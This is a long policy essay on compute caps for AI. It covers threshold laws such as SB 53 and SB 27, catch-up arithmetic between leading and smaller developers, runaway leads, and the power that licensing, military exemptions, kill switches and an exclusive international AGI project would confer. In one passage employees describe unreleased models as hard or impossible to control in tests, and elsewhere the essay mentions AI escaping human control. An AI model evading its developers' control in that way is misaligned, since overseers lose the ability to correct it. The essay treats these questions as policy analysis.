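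In training, each tenfold increase in compute has tended to bring a broadly similar improvement, so a developer with 200 times the compute gets a better model, but not one 200 times as good. That developer can, however, run 200 times as many copies of a given finished model.

### What a cap on training runs misses

In the example, the limit covers all the compute a developer uses. Most of the proposals stated in FLOP instead limit each training run separately, so a developer with more chips can do more runs.

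Under a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, Alps could complete a run of the maximum size about every three and a half days, using all its chips at 30% of peak speed. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed one every 32 minutes. Both could train models of the same size, but OpenAI could try thousands of different methods and datasets in a year and keep the best result, while the Swiss could try about a hundred. Scher and colleagues would prevent some of this by allowing only approved methods in permitted runs and prohibiting research that advances general AI. These rules would bind academics as well as companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

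A training cap does not limit inference, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as much as training. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, its owner has used as much compute to run it as to train it. Apertus reaches that point at 45 trillion tokens, and its owner can keep running it for as long as the hardware lasts.

A developer can also use inference to improve a model's answers, by having the model work on a problem for longer or make many attempts and keeping the best one. If the leader and the community in the example had the same model, the leader could make 200 attempts at each problem for every one the community made. Making many attempts works especially well for computer programs and mathematical proofs, because software can check which attempts succeeded.

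Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty mainly targets training. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or could automate most AI research, governments would have to control inference too, which they say would require more invasive measures. This is one reason they want an agreement soon.

Ansari lists ways to keep a training run's reported compute below a threshold. A developer can divide the work among organisations that report separately. It can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model gains some of the larger model's ability without using as much compute as the larger model's training did. Distillation helps companies that trained large models before a ban, because they can use those models to train new ones below the limit. A newcomer would have to find a large model it was allowed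 to use for this purpose.

A training cap also misses much of a company's research, because each experiment can fall far below it. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, is intended to restrict research directly. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would limit the percentage of its compute that a very large developer could use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage. It would apply only to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, so it would spare every public and community project in the table.

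Among large companies, a percentage limit on research compute would favour those with large consumer businesses, such as Google, over those that mainly do research. If the bill set the limit at 25%, OpenAI, which divided its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025, would have to halve its research share. It could recover the lost research compute by doubling its fleet and using most of the new chips for customers. A laboratory with no customers would have no use for the other 75% of its chips except to rent them out.

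Lifland and colleagues support the bill, and advised one of the organisations sponsoring it, but they found several gaps. A company could avoid much of the limit by doing its research with models trained on less than 10^25 FLOP. It could also let start-ups use its models for research and benefit from their results. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and one with several types of chip could assign them to jobs in whatever way made its research share look smallest.

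### How well does training compute measure ability?

A threshold in FLOP rests on the assumption that models above it are more capable, or more dangerous, than models below it. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that newer small models often beat older large ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model released less than a year earlier. By the standard formula, Llama 3 had used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute.

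The gap is wider between Covenant-72B and Apertus, which did about equally well in English despite a fourteenfold difference in compute. The EU and California thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, so differences this large can decide which law applies to a model.

Anthropic's disclosure is a more serious problem for the existing laws. The company says some Claude models that used no more than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier when they came out. Such a model isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53, however capable it is. Anthropic is probably still covered, because a developer only needs to have trained, or begun training, one larger model. But a company that reached the same level of capability without ever exceeding that threshold would have no duties under the law.

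Fixed thresholds therefore become outdated in two ways. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, frontier runs would reach a threshold set at ten times the largest current run in 20 months, and ordinary commercial models would reach it soon after. Better methods also make models below the threshold more capable. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match the performance of one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs in a little over four years.

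That calculation worries backslashN, who sees Anthropic's figures as bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring large clusters, because small, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues expected this, which is why they would restrict research as well as hardware. They also warn that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

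Legislators can revise a threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and can recommend changes. The European Union can also update its threshold, but Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for doing so automatically. Hooker suggested a moving threshold based on how a model compares with others of its time, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would be safer for a public project than a fixed one, because a model two years behind the leaders would never reach it.

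*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, raised a problem that changing the compute threshold can't fix. Developers were getting more of their improvements from inference, both during training and when people used the finished model. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, covers some of the inference done during training. But if a model becomes much more capable when it uses more compute for each answer, its training compute doesn't determine what it can do. Downloaded weights that are harmless on a laptop may be powerful in a large data centre.

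A limit could instead apply to what training achieves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's own loss figures, but he thinks the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay at the same loss and still produce a much more capable system.

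A limit on loss would also bind different developers from a limit on compute. A small group that discovered a far more efficient method could reach the loss limit without a large cluster, and would face the same restrictions as OpenAI. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, but it would be a poor way to help small developers catch up, because it would stop them as soon as they did.

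A spending test has the opposite effect. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 tied its coverage to large spending on AI research and development to spare smaller developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). An efficient community project would stay outside such a rule even if its model were as capable as a company's. SB 27 counts only spending on research with models above 10^25 FLOP, and Lifland and colleagues fear that rich companies could also stay below its $1 billion threshold by moving some of their research to smaller models.

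## How might a limit narrow the gap between the leaders and everyone else?

A strict cap on compute would reduce the leaders' advantage as soon as it took effect. A limit may also help everyone else in the longer run, because they could catch up while the leaders stood still, no leader could pull so far ahead that nobody could follow, and courts, legislatures and public projects would have more time to adapt.

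### How long would catching up take?

The catch-up argument has three premises:

1. A cap stops the leaders' models from improving.
2. Researchers keep finding methods that need less compute for the same result.
3. Followers can learn those methods and use them well.

If all three hold, a follower eventually matches the leader's last model without ever owning as much hardware. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every h months. After t months, a developer needs only 2^(−t/h) of the original amount. A follower with a fraction f of the leader's compute catches up when that share has fallen to f, so

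t = h × log₂(1/f)

The usual value of h, about 8 months, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 8 × 3.32 = 26.6 months, or 2.2 years. One with a hundredth would need 4.4 years.

More recent estimates are mostly faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, so h is about 3.6 months. This estimate includes post-training improvements, which the older study left out. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, settles on twentyfold a year. At the slow end, Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same.

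| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | h | Follower with a tenth | With a hundredth | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6-fold | 17.7 months | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 14.7 years |
| Epoch AI, low end of range | 2-fold | 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| Historical, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
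| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, high end of range | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and its range has only an 80% chance of containing the true figure. MIRI measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach a given level of ability fell. The rate ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level.

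The third premise is also doubtful. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Covenant-72B roughly matched it in early 2026. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, about a sixteenth of Llama 2's compute should have been enough by then, but Covenant-72B used more than half. Its developers didn't get the full benefit of the better methods that existed, perhaps because they lacked the data and staff of a large company or because training over the internet was less efficient.

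A well-staffed follower can do far better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used for o1, which came out only months earlier, though the o1 figure is a rough guess. The formula seems to describe companies like DeepSeek better than it describes volunteers.

### What if the leader keeps improving?

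A cap on compute doesn't stop a company from improving its methods, so the first premise fails unless the law restricts research too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) divides recent progress into three yearly gains: 1.5-fold from better chips, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better methods. Together they have about the same effect as multiplying training compute by ten every year. A cap on training runs removes the first two gains for a leader already at the limit. After three years, the leader's models would be as good as if they had been trained with 27 times the compute, instead of about 1,000 times.

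A follower using the same methods would also gain 27-fold, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have a tenth. It would reach each level t months after the leader, and this delay would not shrink over time.

Under a cap, a developer behind the leaders can close the gap by getting more hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. On a fixed budget, a developer that starts at a tenth of the cap would reach it in 5.8 years, and one that starts at a hundredth would reach it in 11.5. Without a cap, both would fall further behind, because the compute used for frontier training has been growing fivefold a year.

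*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of improvements in chips and methods. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance. The same improvements that let a small developer reach last year's standard therefore also let the largest one set a new standard.

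Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will keep discovering new abilities first, unless performance reaches a ceiling. A cap on compute weakens the performance effect for the leaders but doesn't end it. A limit based on pretraining loss would impose a performance ceiling without changing the access effect.

The leader could also extend its lead under a cap by keeping its methods secret, though followers have ways to learn them. A small team of academics, for example, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But large companies can copy too, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to adopt any innovation from decentralised training that improves on their own methods.

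Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI thinks it can reduce the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% on a difficult science test, compared with R1's 72%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 34%. Followers lose this option if the leaders keep their best models internal.

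### Do better methods favour large developers?

The catch-up formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and their benefit didn't change much with scale. The transformer's benefit grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the compute used by the older design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

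Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to training runs of about 10^22 FLOP, roughly the scale of a notable model in 2023. They estimated a 3,360-fold saving in compute since 2012 at that scale, compared with perhaps 20-fold for a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP. Two changes that help more as runs get bigger accounted for 88% of the larger saving on a logarithmic scale: the transformer, and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text.

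If this is right, the smallest developers have a much longer halving time than the leaders' record suggests. But the projects discussed here are large enough to get much of the benefit already, since even Pluralis-8B used more than 10^22 FLOP.

The experiments were also very small, with the largest model having 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extend a trend far beyond anything the team tested. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, and notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

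If progress depends on scale, a cap would also stop the leaders from progressing by using existing methods at larger sizes, as they have in the past. It might prevent them from discovering methods whose advantages appear only in very large runs. The leaders would come closer to standing still, as the first premise requires, but there would be fewer new methods to help the followers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A cap would give them more reason to look for efficiency gains that work at a fixed size. A community project could use those too, if someone published them.

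### Will small developers converge on large ones anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that small developers will nearly catch up without any limit on the leaders. They start from the way a model's loss (its prediction error) falls as training compute C rises:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, and no amount of compute brings loss below 1.7. The calculation compares a leader, whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both get the same improvements in chips and methods. On these figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much.

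A small gap in loss can still hide an important difference in ability. For example, few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that can't add may predict text almost as well as one that can. Competition also magnifies small differences, since a slightly better trader or hacker may win most of the time.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) predict in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a sequel with some of the same authors, that whether the gap closes depends on what people want from a model. If the measure of success has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, small developers eventually converge on large ones. If it has no maximum, the gap usually persists and may grow.

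The same pair of models can give both results. Suppose a model has to get every step of a long task right. The longest task it can finish half the time has a number of steps equal to about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step.

| | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Gap in accuracy | Leader's task length | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 2% | 1 percentage point | 69 steps | 34 steps |
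| Later | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.15 percentage points | 1,386 steps | 346 steps |

The follower has almost caught up in accuracy, but the leader's model can now handle tasks four times as long as the follower's can, up from twice as long before. A user who checks the model's work every few steps will hardly notice the difference, but one who wants it to run a large project alone will pay for the leader's version.

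For tasks that can only be done so well, such as translating a letter, small developers should eventually reach the maximum quality anyway, and a cap would only help them reach it sooner. A cap matters more for long projects and direct competition, where followers might otherwise never catch up. Even there, it would stop the leader's compute advantage from growing but wouldn't remove it.

The available data don't yet show the gap narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind closed models in October 2025, and Epoch AI measured a slightly longer lag of four months in early 2026. Most of these open models also come from large companies. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for its Kimi K2.5, about twelve times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

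### Catching up with dangerous abilities

Cheaper training helps criminals as well as universities. Suppose a model that can help someone make a biological weapon first appears at 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, training a model with the same ability would take 10^22 FLOP five years later, which would cost about $28,000 at current rental prices. If the compute needed halves every eight months, reaching that point would take eleven years. Both periods could be longer if the methods that reduce compute work less well at small scales.

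Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover dangerous abilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before those abilities spread. The largest developers could also use their stronger models to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. Using stronger models for defence may not work against biological weapons, where attack could be much easier than defence.

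The time available may be short. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important general tests. Those results don't prove that it had caught up at hacking, but they make it less safe to assume a long lead.

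The most serious objection to the catch-up argument is that faster catch-up helps small developers only until a safety limit starts to apply to them, and many supporters of a cap want it for safety. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators would have to lower a training threshold as dangerous models came to need less compute. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train one, controlling compute would probably become infeasible. Well before then, the falling threshold would reach university clusters and pooled projects.

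### Could a limit prevent a runaway lead?

The leader could pull too far ahead for others to catch up. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up as AI improves, a small lead turns into a large one.

In both cases below, the leader starts with an ability of 2 and the follower with 1. In the first, both abilities double every two years. In the second, each developer's ability grows at a yearly rate of a tenth of its square (dx/dt = 0.1x²), so doubling ability doubles the percentage growth rate.

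| Year | Steady doubling: leader, follower | Ratio | Accelerating growth: leader, follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 2 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 2 | 3.3, 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8, 4 | 2 | 10, 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 9.5, 4.8 | 2 | 20, 1.8 | 11 |

In the second case the follower is always five years behind, but the ratio grows because the leader achieves more and more in those five years. Likewise, if progress began to accelerate, the capability gap between open and closed models would widen even if the lag stayed at four months.

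*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models progress from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts in every science. In the model, the first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A developer three months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished.

A cap would interrupt this. If the law capped everyone's ability at 4 in the accelerating example, the leader would reach the cap after two and a half years and the follower after seven and a half. Without the cap, the leader's ability would grow without limit as year five approached, though in reality something else would slow it first.

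The argument assumes that AI research will speed itself up enough to produce this kind of growth, and that a limit on compute would stop it. Both premises are far from certain. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes the acceleration in its model rather than measuring it. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that leaders' use of AI in their own research was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

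On the second premise, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares two simple formulas for ability. In the first, ability is the quality of the methods (A) times training compute (T). In the second, it is T times the smaller of A and T, so better methods stop helping once A exceeds T. Suppose a cap holds T at 100 and AI researchers raise A from 50 to 1,000. Ability rises from 5,000 to 100,000 under the first formula, but only to 10,000 under the second, which is the maximum possible with that cap.

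The research on scale gives some support to the second formula, which the paper presents as an extreme case. If the first is closer to the truth, the leader could still accelerate under a cap on training runs alone by using the rest of its chips for AI researchers and experiments. Buterin's worst case is a sudden discovery that lets its owner make all the later ones first. A cap would reduce the number of large experiments that might lead to such a discovery, but it couldn't rule one out.

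### Would institutions use the extra time?

Legislation, court cases and public building projects take years, however fast AI improves. A limit that slows AI gives legislatures, courts and public agencies more time to respond to each advance. For example, the 18-month delay before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect would be as long as the whole journey in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

The growth figures in *From AGI to ASI* give a rough idea of how long a cap might delay progress. At tenfold growth a year, progress equal to a thousandfold increase in training compute takes three years. If a cap left only the threefold gain from better methods, the same progress would take 6.3 years. But if methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, it would take 1.9 years without a cap and three with one, a delay of only about a year.

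Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks even limited or temporary restraint could significantly improve safety. He wants governments to be able to slow AI development if the evidence shows they need to, though he worries that many international schemes would also centralise power.

He also warns of an "overhang", a store of unused progress that could harm a society that hasn't adapted to it. Suppose a three-year cap applied only to training runs, and the leading companies kept buying chips. If training runs would otherwise have grown fivefold each year, those companies might be able to start runs 125 times larger almost as soon as the cap ended. Followers that had spent those years catching up would lose much of their gain, and legislators would face several years of change in a few months.

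A limit on chips would leave less of an overhang once lifted, because companies would still have to buy the hardware and build data centres to house it. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre using a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Governments could also lift either kind of limit in stages.

A limit would give institutions extra time, which would help only those that used it. During a three-year cap, a public project could gather data, train engineers and buy computers, but it would need money from the start. The extra three years wouldn't help CalCompute, for example, if California's legislature still hadn't funded it.

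## How might a limit hand more power to a few companies or to the state?

Under a compute limit, officials would decide who gets a permit, which projects are exempt and when the limit ends, and those decisions could favour whoever already has the most compute. This is an objection to the catch-up argument, which assumes that a cap applies equally to everyone. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) raised it early, in defence of open-source AI.

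Howard was answering *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and licences for the most capable models. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that for a computer or a pen. In his view, a regulator that insisted on safety would therefore make companies keep their models to themselves and offer the public a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The companies' own staff could still retrain the full model, study its weights and use it to build the next one. People who wanted power would try to steal the weights or get hired by the companies and agencies in charge.

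Part of this has happened without any licensing law, since the leading companies already keep their strongest models internal. Howard's alternative was to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. People who did harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He reasoned that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. This argument is less reassuring now than in 2023, because companies use their models heavily before release, and some employees have described unreleased ones as difficult or impossible to control in tests.

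### Permits and fixed costs

Under a licensing system, a new company would need permission to build a model as good as the ones its competitors already sell. Howard warned that those competitors could capture the board granting permission, and that the board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Permits favour existing companies most directly when the government bases them on the hardware each company already has. If a leader has 900 units of compute and grows by 50% a year, while a challenger has 90 and doubles every year, the challenger would overtake the leader in about eight years. If the government froze both at their current size, the leader would stay ten times larger for as long as the freeze lasted. A company founded the following year would get no permits unless it could buy some from the leader. If the government auctioned permits instead, existing companies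 would no longer get them free, but the richest bidders would probably still win.

Compliance costs have a similar effect if they are the same for developers of every size. In this invented example, inspections, audits and legal staff cost each developer $20 million a year.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $10 billion | $40 million |
| Fixed cost of compliance | $20 million | $20 million |
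| Cost as a share of spending | 0.2% | 50% |
| Tokens sold in a year | 1,000 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Cost added to each million tokens | $0.02 | $10 |

The small developer would have to charge far more than its rival or lose money on every sale. Delays would hurt it too. If approval took six months, the large company could keep selling its existing models, while a small one with nothing else to sell would spend another $20 million while it waited.

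Supporters of regulation usually answer that the rules should exempt small developers, as the European and Californian thresholds do. A volunteer project below the threshold would have no compliance costs. But a growing company would face all of those costs at once when it crossed the threshold, so it might decide to stay below it, and the exemption would then protect the leading companies from a new competitor.

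A fee that rose with a developer's spending would avoid this. At 0.2% of spending, the small developer would owe $80,000. But some safety work can't be scaled to a developer's spending, because a dangerous model needs the same careful testing no matter who built it.

Joe Carlsmith, who supports restraint, thinks the danger justifies a high standard. He would require evidence of safety at least as detailed as regulators demand for nuclear power or commercial flight, and make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified it. On this view, a company that can't afford to show that its model is safe shouldn't build it. That is a good reason to accept some concentration of power, but it doesn't reduce that concentration.

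### Exempting the military

Governments can also exempt themselves from the rules they write. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that any AI safety regulation would by default exempt the government's own military and the companies that work closely with it. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, because they are willing to do frightening things and easily make mistakes.

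A military exemption could greatly change the balance of power. If two companies have 1,000 units of compute each and the army has 200, the army has a fifth as much as each company. A civilian cap of 100 units would give it twice as much as each. If one of the companies was a defence contractor and the exemption covered its hardware, that company would keep all 1,000 units and have ten times as much as the other. It could also use what it learned from military work to improve its commercial products.

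The most capable AI would then belong to people who already command soldiers. Davidson and colleagues considered heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to use AI to seize power, and under this rule no civilian organisation would have AI that could match theirs.

Liability law wouldn't solve the problem, as Buterin acknowledges, because militaries are largely beyond its reach. An international agreement might do better than a domestic law, because the other governments involved would have a reason to object to military exemptions. Neither the United States nor China would gain much from a treaty that stopped the other country's companies but left that country's military free to train whatever it liked. Scher and colleagues therefore make it a central aim of their treaty to assure each government that the others have no secret projects.

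That assurance would depend on inspections. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the international ban, partly because the treaty had no effective way to verify compliance. An AI treaty would need inspectors to count chips at military sites, where governments least want foreigners to look.

### Who holds the off switch?

Someone who can turn hardware off remotely may gain influence without doing so. A country's hospitals, banks and tax office might run on chips that need a weekly licence from abroad. If losing the chips would cost $100 billion a year and replacing them would take three years, the country would make almost any concession that cost it less than $300 billion. The licence's issuer would lose little by making the threat, because its own chips would keep working.

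A government can achieve the same effect by controlling a developer, even without a switch in the chip. In 2026, for example, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. The more work people hand over to AI, the more a government gains from being able to interrupt it.

Buterin's proposed switch would be harder to use as a threat, because the weekly signatures would authorise either every industrial AI chip in the world or none. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill suggests giving switches to several governments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Nine founding countries would host the project's data centres, with half of the centres in the United States. The leaders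 of all nine would have access to kill switches in case the Americans tried to take over.

Much would depend on how many leaders had to agree to use the switches. If any one of them could act alone, each could threaten to stop the project to win concessions unrelated to AI. If all nine had to agree, the American president could block any use of the switches against the United States.

MacAskill's draft treaty would also use the supply of chips as leverage, by making the right to buy chips as good as an H100 one of the benefits of membership. Switzerland isn't one of the nine founders, so unless it joined later, it could have trouble expanding or replacing Alps, the supercomputer that trained Apertus. Training Apertus would still be legal, because it used less than a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP at which the draft requires approval.

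David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, would rather get rid of advanced chips than rely on switching them off. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila introduces an interview with him by raising the usual objection that under heavy regulation "the most politically connected firms concentrate power among themselves". Krueger said in the interview that letting a government watch everything people do on their computers would be dangerous because it could concentrate power. He would instead eliminate the giant AI data centres, the recent chips and the factories that can make them, and leave consumer devices alone.

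This would treat OpenAI and the Pentagon alike, and nobody could favour one user over another. But public projects, including Alps, would lose their hardware too, and some authority would have to stop every country from rebuilding the factories. Scher and colleagues considered the same idea and estimated that rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving other countries plenty of time to respond. They chose instead to keep the chips under inspection so that people could go on using existing AI.

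### Can a regulator stay out of the business it regulates?

A licence or a switch gives a government power over AI developers without giving it their AI. Carlsmith emphasises this difference in his March 2026 essay. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies that aircraft are safe without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration doesn't make drugs. In both industries, companies compete, run experiments and keep secrets from each other.

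An AI regulator could work in the same way. Before taking a potentially dangerous step, each company would submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the step was safe enough. An agency outside the race would decide whether the company could go ahead, and would keep the company's methods secret from its rivals. Carlsmith accepts that people may find even this power worrying, but points out that governments already have similar power over many new technologies.

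His distinction partly weakens Howard's warning about a licensing board. A corrupt board could still reward its friends and block their competitors, but it couldn't run millions of copies of a model to replace soldiers and civil servants, because it wouldn't have the model. Separating regulators from developers does less to keep an industry competitive. Aviation regulators don't build planes, yet Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners.

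Rival states would find it much harder to keep the two roles apart. Suppose an American company needed an international agency's approval for its next model. The inspectors would have to learn a lot about how the model worked, and some of them might be Chinese or secretly working for China. The American government would expect the company's methods to leak. If the methods reached a hidden Chinese project, that project would advance faster and the limit would hold for less time. China would have the same fears about American inspectors. Within one country, a company can appeal to an agency that isn't in the race, but the two governments have no such neutral party to turn to.

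Carlsmith considers several ways around this, and most of them affect who holds power:

- **Share the secrets.** If every country could see the others' methods, leaks would no longer matter. The leading country would have to give up much of its advantage, and there would be less reason to keep the projects separate.
- **Approve nothing.** A complete halt avoids the need to examine new models. But Carlsmith thinks countries are less likely to accept a limit that offers no way to resume, and doubts that they could maintain one for decades.
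- **Let one side enforce the limit.** A country or coalition could restrain its rivals without asking them to help judge its own models. It would then decide what everyone else could build.
- **Use AI to check the evidence.** AI systems might verify a safety case without revealing the methods to anyone. This would preserve the separation, but governments would first need a system that both sides trusted.

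Carlsmith is most worried about one country or coalition using AI to gain overwhelming military power and then using that power to enforce the limit, even if that country is a democracy. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described something close to this, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply, use AI to become militarily superior, and share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy.

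An agreement might need less force than such plans involve. In Carlsmith's example, a country believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points of risk, which could easily outweigh the benefits of winning.

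If both governments saw the risks this way, each would want to go slowly as long as the other did, and the body overseeing them would need good inspectors more than military force. A leader who thought the danger was imaginary would race anyway, and someone would have to force that country to comply.

Carlsmith leaves open whether restraint would concentrate power overall. Even without restraint, one company or government could become dominant, and a delay might give societies time to adapt their checks and balances. Governments that doubt AI will escape human control might still join an agreement to stop another country from trying to gain military supremacy. But a body able to restrain both the United States and China would probably need stronger powers than existing international agencies have, and it could abuse them. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states.

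He warns people who want restraint for safety's sake not to assume that it will also help with concentration of power. The effect probably depends on the kind of restraint. A company that drops out of the race on its own gives nobody new authority over others, whereas a treaty enforced by one country's army gives that country a great deal.

### One project with no rival

Countries that shared their AI secrets might go further and build the technology together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run jointly. The name can mean a public laboratory that works alongside private companies, which adds another centre of power, or an exclusive project that replaces them, which leaves only one. If three companies had 100 units of compute each and a public laboratory had 50, an exclusive project would combine them into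 one organisation with 350.

MacAskill proposes an exclusive project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members couldn't train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval, and inspectors would check that no such model could do much to automate AI research. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

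MacAskill wants this monopoly for safety reasons. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a project without close competitors could pause for a few months without being overtaken. It could also ban especially dangerous uses and protect its weights more easily. He thinks a group of democracies would be less likely to slide into dictatorship than one country acting alone, because each member would fear the others and insist on safeguards.

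The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15% of the votes, just enough to reach two thirds when combined with the American votes.

Even that check could weaken. Companies and countries that joined later could buy 23% of the shares, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all 23%, and the votes were counted out of the remaining 77%, the American share of the votes would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%. The United States could then reach two thirds of the votes alone, and would need only five other founders to agree. MacAskill says the United States might accept the plan because it would allow it to "entrench its dominance in AI".

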